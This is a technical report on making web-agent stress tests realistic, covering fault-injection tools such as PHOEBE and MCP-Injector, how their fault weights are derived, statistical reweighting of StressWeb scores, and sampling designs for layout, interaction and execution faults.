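No published study seems to have tested whether a web agent's score under perturbation predicts its success on live sites. Benchmark designers usually argue instead that their test sites resemble real ones. *WebForge* (2026), for instance, describes generated websites that copy content and design ideas from real sites and add pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. These features are good reasons to expect some similarity, but they don't establish how much.

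Training results offer indirect support. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on artificial websites, using short exercises such as setting a filter or dragging an item. With a planner to break tasks into such steps, the model's success rate rose by 19.4 points on unseen artificial sites, 16.1 on Online-Mind2Web and 20.0 on WebVoyager. Skills learned on artificial sites evidently help on live ones, although part of the gain comes from the planner. The exercises contained no injected faults, so the result doesn't extend to fault handling.

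Robotics researchers have run the kind of test that is missing for web benchmarks by trying the same control programs in simulation and on physical robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that one simulator's scores correlated at 0.989 with real results across eight programs. In *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), the rankings of nine models in simulation and reality correlated at only 0.18 to 0.58, and the match was worst on tasks that required precise alignment. Some simulators predict real results well and others hardly at all, so a web benchmark's resemblance to real websites is not enough alone to show how well its scores predict real results.

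A benchmark that predicts live results can reduce the number of live runs needed. Suppose a tester runs an agent on 100 live tasks, on benchmark copies of those tasks, and on thousands of other benchmark tasks. If the agent does better on the 100 copies than on the other benchmark tasks, the live tasks were probably easier than average too, and the tester can adjust the live estimate downwards. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of ρ and the tester can run almost unlimited benchmark tasks, the best adjustment multiplies the variance of the live estimate by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 0.19, which gives the same precision as running about five times as many live tasks. At 0.3, the factor is 0.91, equivalent to running only about a tenth more. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes the same pattern in SureSim, a method that combines simulated and real robot trials.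 The simulated trials added no precision when the correlation was low.

For web agents, the test would need a dozen or more agents, each scored on the undisturbed benchmark, the perturbed benchmark and live websites. A strong agent will tend to do well on all three, so a correlation between the perturbed and live scores would prove little by itself. The perturbed score would have to predict live success better than the undisturbed score does.

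## Fault injection calibrated to recorded incidents

Engineers can try to make injected faults realistic from the start by basing them on records of real ones. A tool called PHOEBE bases its faults on errors in running programs, and MCP-Injector uses bug reports. Neither works on web pages, but a web tester doing the same would face many of the same choices.

### Injecting natural errors at higher rates

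A program makes a system call when it needs the operating system to do something, such as open a file or send data. If the call fails, the program receives an error code. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2020) describes PHOEBE, which records the errors that occur naturally in these calls and then injects the same errors more often. Zhang and colleagues monitored HedWig, an email server, for 24 hours and TTorrent, a program for downloading files, for six.

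PHOEBE divides the record into 15-second intervals and calculates how often each type of call failed with each error code. It takes the 95th percentile of these rates as the highest natural rate, which leaves out extreme intervals. One of three rules then sets the injection rate:

- **Rare errors:** if the highest rate is below 5%, PHOEBE injects the error at 5%.
- **Fluctuating errors:** if the rate varies a lot between intervals, PHOEBE injects the error at its highest natural rate.
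- **Steady errors:** otherwise, PHOEBE multiplies the highest rate by 1.2, up to a limit of 100%.

| Rule | Natural error | Highest natural rate | Injected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | HedWig sends data over a closed connection | 4.6% | 5% |
| Fluctuating | TTorrent waits for another part of the program and times out | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| Steady | HedWig waits for another part of the program and times out | 49.0% | 58.8% |

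The first rule makes a rare error common enough to study. The second keeps the program in its worst observed conditions, and the third makes those conditions slightly worse to test whether the program has a breaking point.

The method exposed weaknesses that did not show up in normal operation. Without injection, HedWig correctly delivered 1,910 of 1,911 test emails. When 5% of its sending calls failed with the closed-connection error, it delivered none correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tried injecting random error codes at a rate of 50%. The random codes missed some crashes that the natural errors caused, and they caused other failures with errors that had never occurred in the programs.

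An error that PHOEBE never recorded could still be realistic, because a day of monitoring will usually miss an outage that happens once a month.

Short intervals can also make a rare error look common. HedWig tried to create a directory six times during the day and failed once. The interval with the failure had only three such calls, so its failure rate was 33%. Because the rate came from only one interval, it had no variance, and PHOEBE classed the error as steady. The third rule then gives an injection rate of 40%. A restaurant's website would have the same problem, since one failure among three bookings in an hour is weak evidence of the site's usual failure rate.

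### Getting back to natural frequencies

Closed connections caused about 0.03% of HedWig's sending calls to fail over the whole day, so PHOEBE raised the rate almost 180-fold. The share of emails that failed during the experiment is therefore not a usable estimate of the share that would fail in ordinary use.

A tester can sometimes correct for this by reweighting the results. Suppose a booking site drops one submission in 1,000, and a tester raises the rate to one in ten. In 1,000 bookings, the site drops about 100 submissions, and the agent fails on 40 of those. The failure rate in the experiment is 4%, but at the natural rate it would be 0.001 × 40% = 0.04%.

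This correction works only if the agent handles each fault equally well at both rates, which isn't true of an agent that retries. Suppose the agent notices every dropped submission and clicks Confirm once more. In the experiment, the second click also fails one time in ten, so the agent handles 90% of the faults. If drops are independent on the real site, the second click fails only one time in 1,000 and the agent handles 99.9%. Reweighting the experiment's results would overestimate the real site's failure rate by a factor of 100.

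The tester could avoid this by injecting at most one dropped submission per task. But real drops may not be independent, because an overloaded server that loses one submission is likely to lose the next. The tester therefore needs to know how long faults last as well as how often they start.

### Tools that agents call directly

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for AI agents to call external tools. The tools run on programs called MCP servers. An agent could call a restaurant's booking tool with a date, a time and a party size, and receive a structured reply, instead of filling in a form and clicking Confirm.

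MCP-Injector sits between the agent and the server, much as WAREX's proxy sits between the browser and the website. Iannillo, Owotogbe, Natella and colleagues designed it to imitate six kinds of failure (*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, 2026). It can return an explicit error, delay the reply by 30 seconds or never reply at all. It can also change a few characters in the reply, replace about a third of its words, or return the wrong type of data.

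Each failure can have one of three durations. A permanent fault affects every later call, a transient fault affects one call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. That makes 18 combinations, and the tool needs a weight for each.

### From bug reports to 18 weights

Iannillo and colleagues started with 1,774 public code repositories for MCP servers. They collected up to 200 recent bug reports and proposed code changes from each and combined related items into 103,166 discussion threads. They then removed duplicates, build problems, threads in other languages and other unsuitable material, which left 57,240 threads.

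GPT-4o then classified each thread by failure type and duration. It found no failure in 42,411 threads and couldn't identify the type in 261. Another 744 described a known type of failure with an unclear duration. The weights came from the remaining 13,824 incidents.

| Failure | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
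| Incorrect output | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
| No reply | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Delayed reply | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Total | 12,616 | 1,104 | 104 | 100% |

Each cell's weight is its number of incidents divided by 13,824. Permanent explicit errors, for example, have a weight of 9,075/13,824, or 65.6%. Permanent faults of all kinds make up 91.3% of the total.

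As a check, two researchers independently labelled 117 threads, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 for type of failure and 0.80 for duration. These figures appear to measure agreement between the two researchers. They show that people can apply the categories consistently, but not how often GPT-4o chose the right one.

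Even a small error rate in GPT-4o's labels could distort the shares of rare categories. If 5% of the 12,616 incidents labeled permanent were really transient, there would be about 735 transient incidents instead of 104. Their share would rise sevenfold, from 0.75% to 5.3%, while the permanent share would fall from 91% to 87%.

Such data can need a lot of manual checking. In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) started from the same 1,774 repositories but wanted only faults specific to MCP. In a pilot sample of 100 items that labels or keywords had marked as bugs, 80 were general programming problems. After further filtering, they read 2,016 threads by hand and confirmed 833 relevant faults. Iannillo and colleagues defined failure more broadly, so their error rate could be much lower, but a similar manual check would have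 measured it.

### How reports differ from operating rates

The weights match the relative frequency of incidents in public reports. Like patch counts, they don't reflect how many calls each fault affected, so they can't be used to work out how often a tool fails.

Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, classified 407 MCP-related issues and asked 41 practitioners which kinds of fault they had met. Across 29 fault types, the rankings from the issues and the survey had a correlation of 0.587, so faults that were common in the reports also tended to be common in practice. But there were large exceptions. Problems with handling a tool's reply and with making a tool available to agents appeared in almost the same number of issues (18 and 19), but about 67% of practitioners had met the first kind and only 27% the second.

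That survey also can't supply operating rates, because someone who has met a fault once counts the same as someone who meets it every day.

As with website bugs, public reports probably exaggerate the share of permanent faults. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile. They also note that its shape is in line with a study of 520 software faults from space missions, in which 61.4% were bugs that behave consistently. But the other 38.6% in that study were of other kinds, while intermittent and transient faults make up 8.7% of their profile.

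The bias could be large enough to explain a gap of that size. If developers were eight times as likely to report a permanent fault as a briefer one, correcting for this would reduce the 12,616 permanent incidents to 1,577, compared with 1,208 others. Permanent faults would then make up 57% of the total instead of 91%.

Testing live servers doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) reports 21 verified failures from ten public MCP servers. To avoid causing harm, the tests used requests such as a call to a nonexistent tool, and did not overload servers or try to change their data. They therefore missed rate limits, timeouts and actions that a server only partly completed. A web tester would have similar reasons not to overload someone else's booking site.

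The choice of servers can introduce bias too. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), most published servers can't simply be started and used, so researchers tend to study popular ones or ones they managed to get working. Websites are easier to open, but a sample of open-source shops could still have different faults from the commercial sites where people send their agents.

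### What happened to the agents

Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in three agent frameworks, which pass messages between the model and its tools. Each pair of model and framework attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: without the proxy, with the proxy but no faults, and with the calibrated faults. GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and runs that didn't finish under faults scored zero.

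The faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework, so most of the drop came from worse answers.

The larger model was no better at keeping its score when tools failed. But the confidence interval was wide, so a moderate advantage for either model is still possible. The experiment is also weak evidence about the much stronger models now in use.

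The size of the drop partly reflects how broad the faults were, since every fault in the profile applies to all of the agent's tools. Once a run drew a permanent explicit error, every later call failed, whichever tool the agent tried. A typical bug report is more likely to concern one broken tool, and an agent could then switch to another.

When every tool is broken, an agent can complete a task only from its own knowledge, and the grading rewarded this. In one run, an agent calculated unit conversions from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. In another, an agent told the user that it couldn't reach the map search, offered a different approach, and scored zero on every measure. The second response would be right for a restaurant booking, because no agent can book a table from memory.

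The score of 3.23 therefore isn't an estimate of fault-tolerance coverage. Such an estimate would first need a definition of what counts as handling a permanent fault. For example, an agent that accurately reports that the booking failed could count as handling the fault, even though the user still has no reservation.

### The faults that agents actually met

MCP-Injector draws faults according to 18 weights, but a permanent fault then affects every later call, so the mix of faults that agents met differed from the weights. Van der Kouwe and colleagues call this kind of difference distortion. Permanent faults made up 91.3% of the total weight but 99.5% of the injected events.

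Agents' reactions also changed the mix of events. Permanently incorrect output had a weight of 12.5% but caused 28.9% of the events. An agent may soon give up after an explicit error, but it keeps calling a tool that returns plausible wrong answers.

Intermittent and transient faults together produced only 9 of the 1,905 injected events. The main reason is the formula for how often an intermittent fault strikes. For each type of failure, the chance that it affects a call is

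0.3 × intermittent incidents / permanent incidents.

For explicit errors, the chance per call is 0.3 × 669/9,075, or about 2.2%. An intermittent fault lasts 4.3 calls on average, so it causes only about 0.1 explicit errors. Half of the runs with faults made no more than two tool calls, which further reduced the chance of an error.

The formula also treats the number of developers who reported an intermittent fault as a measure of how often that fault occurs, though the two are unrelated. A bug with a single report might break every second call. Iannillo and colleagues found no reliable information in the threads about how long such episodes last, and they chose the 0.3 themselves.

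As a result, the experiment provides almost no evidence about brief faults, the ones an agent can overcome by retrying. Testing brief faults separately and applying the weights afterwards would provide that evidence more efficiently than adding runs with the same weights.

The three frameworks also had very different exposure to faults.

| Framework | Average faults per run | Extra points lost compared with LangChain |
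|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | 8.6 | 0.93 |
| LangChain | 2.3 | 0 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 1.8 | 0.84 |

MCP-Bench's framework plans several tool calls at a time and makes far more of them, so a permanent fault affects it more often. Its lower score could be due to this exposure, worse handling of each fault, or both. Exposure can't be the whole explanation, since the OpenAI framework encountered fewer faults than LangChain and still appeared to lose more points. But the evidence for both differences is weak, because the 95% interval for MCP-Bench's extra loss runs from 0.01 to 1.86 points and the one for OpenAI's includes zero.

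Additional faults within a run did not clearly lower the score, probably because the first permanent fault had already disabled the tools. If the faults were brief, each one would give the agent another chance to make a mistake, so the number of faults should matter more.

Of the 450 runs in the fault condition, 55 met no fault, because 29 made no tool call and 26 were assigned an intermittent fault that never occurred. Excluding these 55 runs raises the drop in the average score from 60% to 67%. However, the agents in the 29 runs avoided faults by choosing not to call a tool, so excluding those runs changes which agents and tasks the average represents.

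### Fault profiles set by hand

Without incident data, a designer has to choose the fault rates directly. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines light, medium and heavy fault profiles. It tests agents on simulated scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks, both without faults and under the medium profile, in which 17.5% of tool calls fail. A quarter of the faults are brief timeouts, a quarter are temporary rate limits, and a fifth are incomplete replies. The rest are outdated data and changes in data format. The paper describes plausible causes for these faults but has no field data on how often they occur.

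An agent can recover from 70% of the faults in this profile by retrying, whereas MCP-Injector's profile gives more than 90% of its weight to permanent faults. Suppose an agent handles 90% of the faults that end by themselves and 20% of those that don't. Its coverage would be about 69% under the first profile and about 26% under MCP-Injector's, if all of MCP-Injector's intermittent and transient faults end by themselves. Both profiles are plausible tests, and in this example the choice between them changes coverage more than most differences between agents would.

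*ReliabilityBench* also compares fault types, with 80 runs for each. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits reduce success the most, but a gap of four runs could easily be due to chance. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the success rates are out of date.

The counts of faults that agents met and recovered from are more useful. Agents using a simple loop of reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of the 47 faults they met, and agents that also reflected on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. These counts are close to what a coverage estimate needs, because they separate how often agents met faults from how often they recovered.

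Unlike MCP-Injector's profiles, configured profiles include an explicit failure rate per call, so a tester who later measures the real rate can replace the invented one.

### Applying the same steps to web pages

None of these studies calibrates faults on web pages, but many of their techniques would work there. A proxy can inject errors and delays, a fixed random seed can make the choice of faults repeatable, and a log can record each fault that reaches the agent.

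That log is necessary because some planned faults never reach their target. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into messages between cooperating agents, including agents working on WebArena tasks. The fault reached its target in 15,882 of the 16,200 runs planned with faults, and they excluded the other 318 from their analysis of the effects.

A web tester would also need a fault that MCP-Injector's profile lacks, in which the site completes an action but the confirmation is lost. After such a fault on a restaurant's site, an agent that tries again could book two tables. MCP-Injector can return an error or withhold a reply without contacting the real server, so the requested action never happens.

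Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this kind of fault by letting an action take effect and then losing or delaying the response. Simple agent software repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. Software that kept a lasting record of each action and used a fixed identifier to block duplicates never did. Xu detected the duplicates using a separate record of what had happened on the target system. A booking benchmark could use the site's database in the same way. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Xu measured how often their faults occur in practice.

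The amount of usable data differs between the three classes of web fault. Execution faults suit PHOEBE's approach best. A site's owner can calculate the failure rate per request from the site's logs, which also show when each outage began and ended. Those times would replace the guessed durations in MCP-Injector. The logs would still omit submissions that fail without an error code, and few companies publish such logs.

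For layout faults, a tester could record the size and timing of shifts that occur naturally during agents' own visits, then replay them more often. A monitor like PHOEBE couldn't count intended redesigns, because they aren't errors.

Interaction faults fit MCP-Injector's approach better, since a button that does nothing often produces no error code but may lead to a bug report. Open-source shopping and course platforms have public bug reports that a language model could sort by fault type and duration. Weights based on these reports would have the same bias toward lasting faults, and changed click rules would probably be missing altogether.

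## A sampling design for layout, interaction and execution faults

To turn perturbation scores into an estimate for real websites, a tester has to weight the faults, work out how often a task meets one, and separate the harm faults do from the agent's ordinary failures. The calculations in this section are this report's own, and they use published scores where these exist and invented figures where nobody seems to have measured the quantity.

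### Reweighting StressWeb's results

StressWeb (Bai et al.) tested eight models on the same 149 tasks under six perturbations. The table shows average checkpoint scores for two of the models, calculated with three sets of weights.

| Perturbation or weighting | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual distortion | 41.6% | 49.1% |
| Page-code noise | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| Action failure | 47.7% | 45.5% |
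| Pop-ups | 42.3% | 39.8% |
| Explained remapping | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Unexplained remapping | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Average, equal weights | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Average, half the weight on visual distortion and a tenth on each other type | 41.7% | 43.3% |
| Average, no weight on remapping and a quarter on each other type | 45.8% | 46.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 leads when all six types have equal weight, but GPT-5.2 leads once visual distortion has more than about 37% of the weight and the other five types share the rest equally. Without remapped clicks, whose frequency on real sites is unknown, the two models score almost the same.

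None of these sets of weights comes from field data, so none establishes the ranking for real sites. But some comparisons don't depend on the weights. o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5.2 under every perturbation, so it ranks higher however the six are weighted. In 19 of the 28 pairs of models, one model scored at least as high as the other under all six. A tester without field data can report those 19 orderings, subject to sampling error, and leave the other nine pairs unranked.

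Reweighting also assumes that an agent handles a given type of fault about equally well on other sites. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *AgentPerturb*. They altered the instructions, policy documents, carried-over context and tool descriptions that ten models received in two sets of tasks. Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% of its clean score on professional work such as investment banking, the smallest loss of the ten, but 28.1% on tasks in everyday software, which put it in the middle. With only 25 tasks in each set, some of this difference could be chance, but it is a good reason to sample different kinds of website as well as different faults.

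### How much the scores could vary by chance

If each of the 149 tasks were an independent pass or fail, a score near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/149), or about 8 percentage points.

The tasks are not fully independent, because they share ten websites. An agent that can't operate the calendar site's date picker may fail most of the calendar tasks. With about 15 tasks per site and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes on the same site, the variance is 1 + 13.9 × 0.1 = 2.39 times as large, and the margin grows to about 12 points. Ten sites are also too few to measure that correlation well. Xu likewise warns about his own fault-injection results that grouping related observations doesn't guarantee valid conclusions when there are few groups.

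The figures of 8 and 12 points are approximate because StressWeb gives partial credit for the checkpoints an agent passes. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the pass-or-fail formula gives margins that are too wide for partial scores. If an agent passed a quarter of the checkpoints on half of the tasks and three quarters on the rest, its average would be 50%, but its margin would be 4 points instead of 8. Averaging over six perturbations also narrows the margin, but by less than averaging over six separate sets of tasks would, because a task that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the others.

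Comparing two models normally adds their uncertainties. Two independent margins of 8 points give a margin of about 11 on the difference. But both models attempted the same tasks, so a tester can subtract their scores task by task, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. Miller's formula for the standard error of the paired difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their task scores. At r = 0.5, the margin on the difference falls from 11 points to 8. The calculation needs the score for every task, and StressWeb's published averages don't include them. From the averages alone, neither Claude Opus 4.5's lead of 2.4 points nor GPT-5.2's lead of 1.5 points is enough to show which model is better.

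Published margins of error may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the correct margins would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones.

### From failed actions to affected tasks

If each action fails independently with probability p, a task of n actions has at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. StressWeb's action-failure condition uses p = 0.35, which the table compares with an illustrative rate of 0.01. People needed about 7 actions for a clean StressWeb task, and agents took 62 on average.

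| Failure probability per action | Actions | Tasks that meet a fault | Share of those that meet exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7 | 95% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 7% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 62 | 46% | 72% |

On the same site, an average StressWeb agent would therefore encounter a fault on almost half of its tasks, compared with one in fifteen tasks for a person.

Let e be the share of tasks that meet a fault. The overall success rate is

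(1 − e) × success without a fault + e × success with a fault.

Suppose an agent completes 55% of tasks without a fault and 49% with one. Its overall success rate is 54.6% if faults occur in 7% of tasks, 52.2% if they occur in 46%, and 49.3% if they occur in 95%. Long tasks have more faults and are often harder even without them, so the tester should calculate the overall rate separately for short and long tasks and then average the results.

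Schirmeier and colleagues split a program's failure probability in the same way, with one term for runs with no faults, another for runs with one fault, and so on. They set the no-fault term to zero because their test programs always produce the right output when memory stays intact. Web agents often fail on a working site, so their no-fault term may be the largest.

The success rate with a fault must be measured on runs that have a realistic number of faults. At a fault rate of 0.01 per action, nearly all seven-action tasks with any fault have exactly one, while at 0.35, the rate in StressWeb's action-failure condition, most have several. Scores from that condition would therefore make rare faults look more harmful than they are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) sets a fault probability of 0.2 for tool-using agents. If that applies to every tool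 call, 89% of ten-call runs will have at least one fault.

Real failures also come in bursts, which changes how many tasks encounter a failure even when the average rate stays the same. Suppose 1% of actions fail because a site is down 1% of the time. A quick seven-action booking then has about a 1% chance of hitting an outage, in which case every action fails. If actions failed independently at the same rate, the booking would have about a 7% chance of encountering at least one failure.

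### Agents that also fail on clean sites

Coverage is less straightforward for an agent that completes only 55% of clean tasks than for a flight computer that works correctly until a fault occurs, because some of the agent's failures on a faulty site would have happened without the fault. A natural alternative is to count how many of the tasks the agent completes on the clean site it still completes with the fault.

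The two success rates aren't enough to determine that. Suppose the agent completes 55 of 100 tasks without perturbations and 49 with them. The table shows the two extreme ways to get those totals.

| Outcome | Least overlap | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both runs | 4 | 49 |
| Success only in the clean run | 51 | 6 |
| Success only in the perturbed run | 45 | 0 |
| Failure in both runs | 0 | 45 |
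| Coverage among clean successes | 4/55 = 7% | 49/55 = 89% |

Rabanser and colleagues define fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. For this agent it would be 49/55, or 89%, the top of the range. Bai and colleagues use the same ratio to measure how much performance a model retains. The ratio equals coverage only if a fault never turns a failed task into a successful one. That is plausible for a dropped submission, but less so for a pop-up or a new layout, which may lead the agent to try a different route that happens to work.

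Publishing all four counts would remove the uncertainty about the overlap. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a study of household robots, does so for each of its twelve perturbations. The counts would also help explain odd results. In *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for phone agents, one agent's success rate fell only 2.3 points when pop-ups, notifications and similar interruptions appeared. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its low clean success rate of 43.1%, which left it less to lose, but it could still have lost 43 points. The four counts would show whether the agent handled most interruptions, or failed some tasks it had completed without them and completed almost as many that it had failed.

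### Why each task needs several runs

As with BreakingWeb, running each task once with the fault and once without it mixes the fault's effect with chance. If an agent has a 60% chance of completing a booking with or without a pop-up, it will succeed only without the pop-up in 24% of pairs (0.6 × 0.4) and only with it in another 24%, even though the pop-up has no effect.

In practice, an agent's results vary between runs of the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. The gap in overall score between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make it choose the same words every time, didn't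 remove the variation.

Scores also vary between repeated runs for other kinds of agent. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which compares agent configurations on research tasks, differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, more than differences between configurations did. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business web software. Two models had the same best score of 0.80 on an expense claim, but one could not reproduce it reliably.

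A second set of clean runs gives the tester a baseline for the perturbed runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar control, comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. Suppose an agent repeats 80% of its clean successes on a second clean attempt and 70% of them when a fault is present. The fault accounts for only 10 of the 30 points lost in the perturbed runs, because the other 20 are lost without it. It therefore reduces repeat successes by an eighth.

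Repeated runs also show which tasks the fault affects. If an agent completes a booking in all five clean runs and in none of five perturbed runs, the fault almost certainly affects that task. If it completes three out of five in both conditions, the runs show no sign of harm. The tester should reset the site before every run so that an earlier booking doesn't change what the agent sees.

Each additional repeat of the same tasks adds less precision to the overall average. In Miller's example, the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two runs per task instead of one reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. For 149 independent tasks, four runs each would lower the margin of error from 8 points to 5.7, while running 596 different tasks once would lower it to 4. Testers should therefore add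 tasks to make the average more precise, and add repeats to learn what a fault does to each task. Three to five runs per condition is a reasonable compromise.

### A plan for each class of fault

Layout, interaction and execution faults need different sampling plans because they occur at different times and leave different records. In the table, the sampling frame is the list the tester draws cases from, and the solvability check confirms that someone could still complete the task.

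| | Layout | Interaction | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault unit | One movement of a control the agent is about to use | One control that responds wrongly or unusually during a visit | One request that goes wrong, with the length of the disruption |
| Sampling frame | Actions in the agent's own visits to live sites | Controls and page states that users' tasks reach | Requests in the site's logs |
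| Location and timing | Controls in proportion to use, between screenshot and click | The control and the page state that triggers the fault | Before or after the site stores the change |
| Severity scale | What lies under the old click position | Extra actions a person needs, and whether the page explains the change | Duration, and whether the action is lost, repeated or altered |
| Source of weights | Browser records of layout shifts | Bug reports and a survey of live controls | Site logs compared with the database |
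| Solvability check | The control is visible and works after a fresh look | A script completes the task using only the agent's actions | The site recovers within the time limit |

Several benchmarks already check in some form that perturbed tasks can still be solved. In *AgentPerturb*, a separate language model confirms that each change alters only one thing, keeps the goal and leaves a way to succeed. Automatic tests support this check where they exist. Bai and colleagues' human testers passed every checkpoint in every condition, which is stronger evidence because they did the tasks themselves. For websites, a script that completes each perturbed task is a practical addition, since the tester can rerun it whenever the site or the fault changes.

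### Layout: movement between looking and clicking

An agent that clicks by position can miss a control that moves after the agent has looked at the page. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls this a stale action, which the agent chooses from one screen and performs on a later one. A premature observation happens when the agent looks before the page is ready. The tester should record the two separately, because checking the page again before clicking would prevent many stale actions, while waiting longer before looking would prevent premature observations.

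An agent's action can be stale because the page has time to change between observation and action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average delay of 6.5 seconds on ten desktop tasks. Suppose an advertisement loads at a random moment during a page's first ten seconds and moves the page's content, and the agent looks after two seconds. With a 6.5-second delay, the chance that the content moves between the look and the click is 65%, compared with 5% for a person who clicks half a second after looking.

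A benchmark has to let the page change during that delay. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) reports that many test programs capture the page, wait for the agent's action, carry it out and only then capture the page again, and that some freeze the task while they wait. A frozen page can't produce a stale action, however realistic its layout faults are. The tester should keep the page running in real time and draw the timing of each shift from recorded visits.

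What lies under the old click position after a layout shift is a better measure of the shift's severity than Google's layout shift score. The click may still land on the right button, fall on blank space, open something harmless, or press a control such as Cancel Booking. The tester can work out which of these applies to each recorded shift without running the agent again.

The browser can supply most of the data for the weights. Its record of layout shifts includes those just after a click, which Google's layout-shift score leaves out. The tester should keep them. The main page's record omits shifts inside embedded frames, which some sites use for payment forms, so the tester has to collect those from the frames. If shifts spoil about 2% of clicks, estimating that rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 independent clicks, or roughly 430 seven-click tasks. Clicks on the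 same site tend to be alike, so the tester would need more than that, but a small team could still manage it.

Public data are useful mainly for choosing a range of stable and unstable sites to visit. *CLS distribution* (2026) gives a layout shift score of 0.03 for the typical desktop site in October 2026 and above 0.22 for the worst tenth. HTTP Archive publishes similar figures.

Movement during loading is therefore the fault that outside researchers can sample best today. Redesigns need a separate sample, drawn from successive versions of the same sites. There is still no basis for choosing a weight for permanently tilted or distorted pages.

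### Interaction: controls that break or follow unusual rules

A broken or unusual control usually stays that way for the whole visit, so the formula for independent action failures doesn't apply. If the Confirm button needs a double click, an agent that single-clicks it 50 times has met one fault, not 50. Exposure depends on how many different controls the task requires, so an agent that takes more actions may not meet more of these faults.

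The sampling frame should list each control together with the state of the page. A "Confirm" button gets one entry for a new form and another for a form whose date the user has changed, because a bug may appear only in the second state. The tester can draw part of the list from clean runs and should add the pages that agents reach only after a mistake.

Bug reports from open-source sites can supply realistic broken controls for the list, but they overrepresent lasting faults, as do the reports behind MCP-Injector, Iannillo and colleagues' tool. Bug reports from these sites also leave out unusual click rules that the designers intended.

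A survey of live controls could supply the missing figure for click rules. The tester would draw controls at random from pages that tasks reach, operate each by hand, and note whether it needs a double click, a drag or a hover. If none of 1,000 controls needed a double click, the true share would be at most about 0.3%, and no more than about 2% of tasks with seven controls would include one. StressWeb's remapping scores would then deserve very little weight for ordinary sites. If the tester found many such controls on file managers and hardly any on restaurant sites, the two kinds of site could be weighted differently.

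A tester can measure severity by counting the extra actions a person needs, but this count misses differences that matter to agents. For example, StressWeb's remapped clicks barely slowed people but trapped many agents. The tester should therefore also record whether the page explains the new rule and whether a wrong click has consequences.

For this class of faults, a person's success doesn't show that an agent could complete the task, because an agent can perform only the actions its software offers. If the software has no double-click command, the agent can't operate a control that needs one, even though a person easily could. The agent's users would experience this failure, but it results from the missing command and doesn't measure the model's ability to adapt. Running a script restricted to the same actions before the experiment would show whether the task can be completed with them.

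Testers can currently sample realistic types of broken control, but they can't reliably say how often each type occurs. Until someone does the survey, results for interaction faults are best reported separately for each type, without an average.

### Execution: requests that fail before or after they take effect

A request lost on its way to the site and a reply lost on its way back look the same to an agent, but the agent can safely resubmit only in the first case.

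Tests that include only lost requests favour agents that always retry. In *AndroidReality*, dropped, delayed and frozen actions caused the smallest losses for most agents, and Liu and colleagues explain that agents naturally repeat an action when the screen doesn't change as expected. Suppose such an agent handles 95% of lost requests but only 10% of lost replies. Its coverage is 86.5% if a tenth of the faults are lost replies but 52.5% if half are, so the benchmark needs to include both kinds of fault in realistic proportions.

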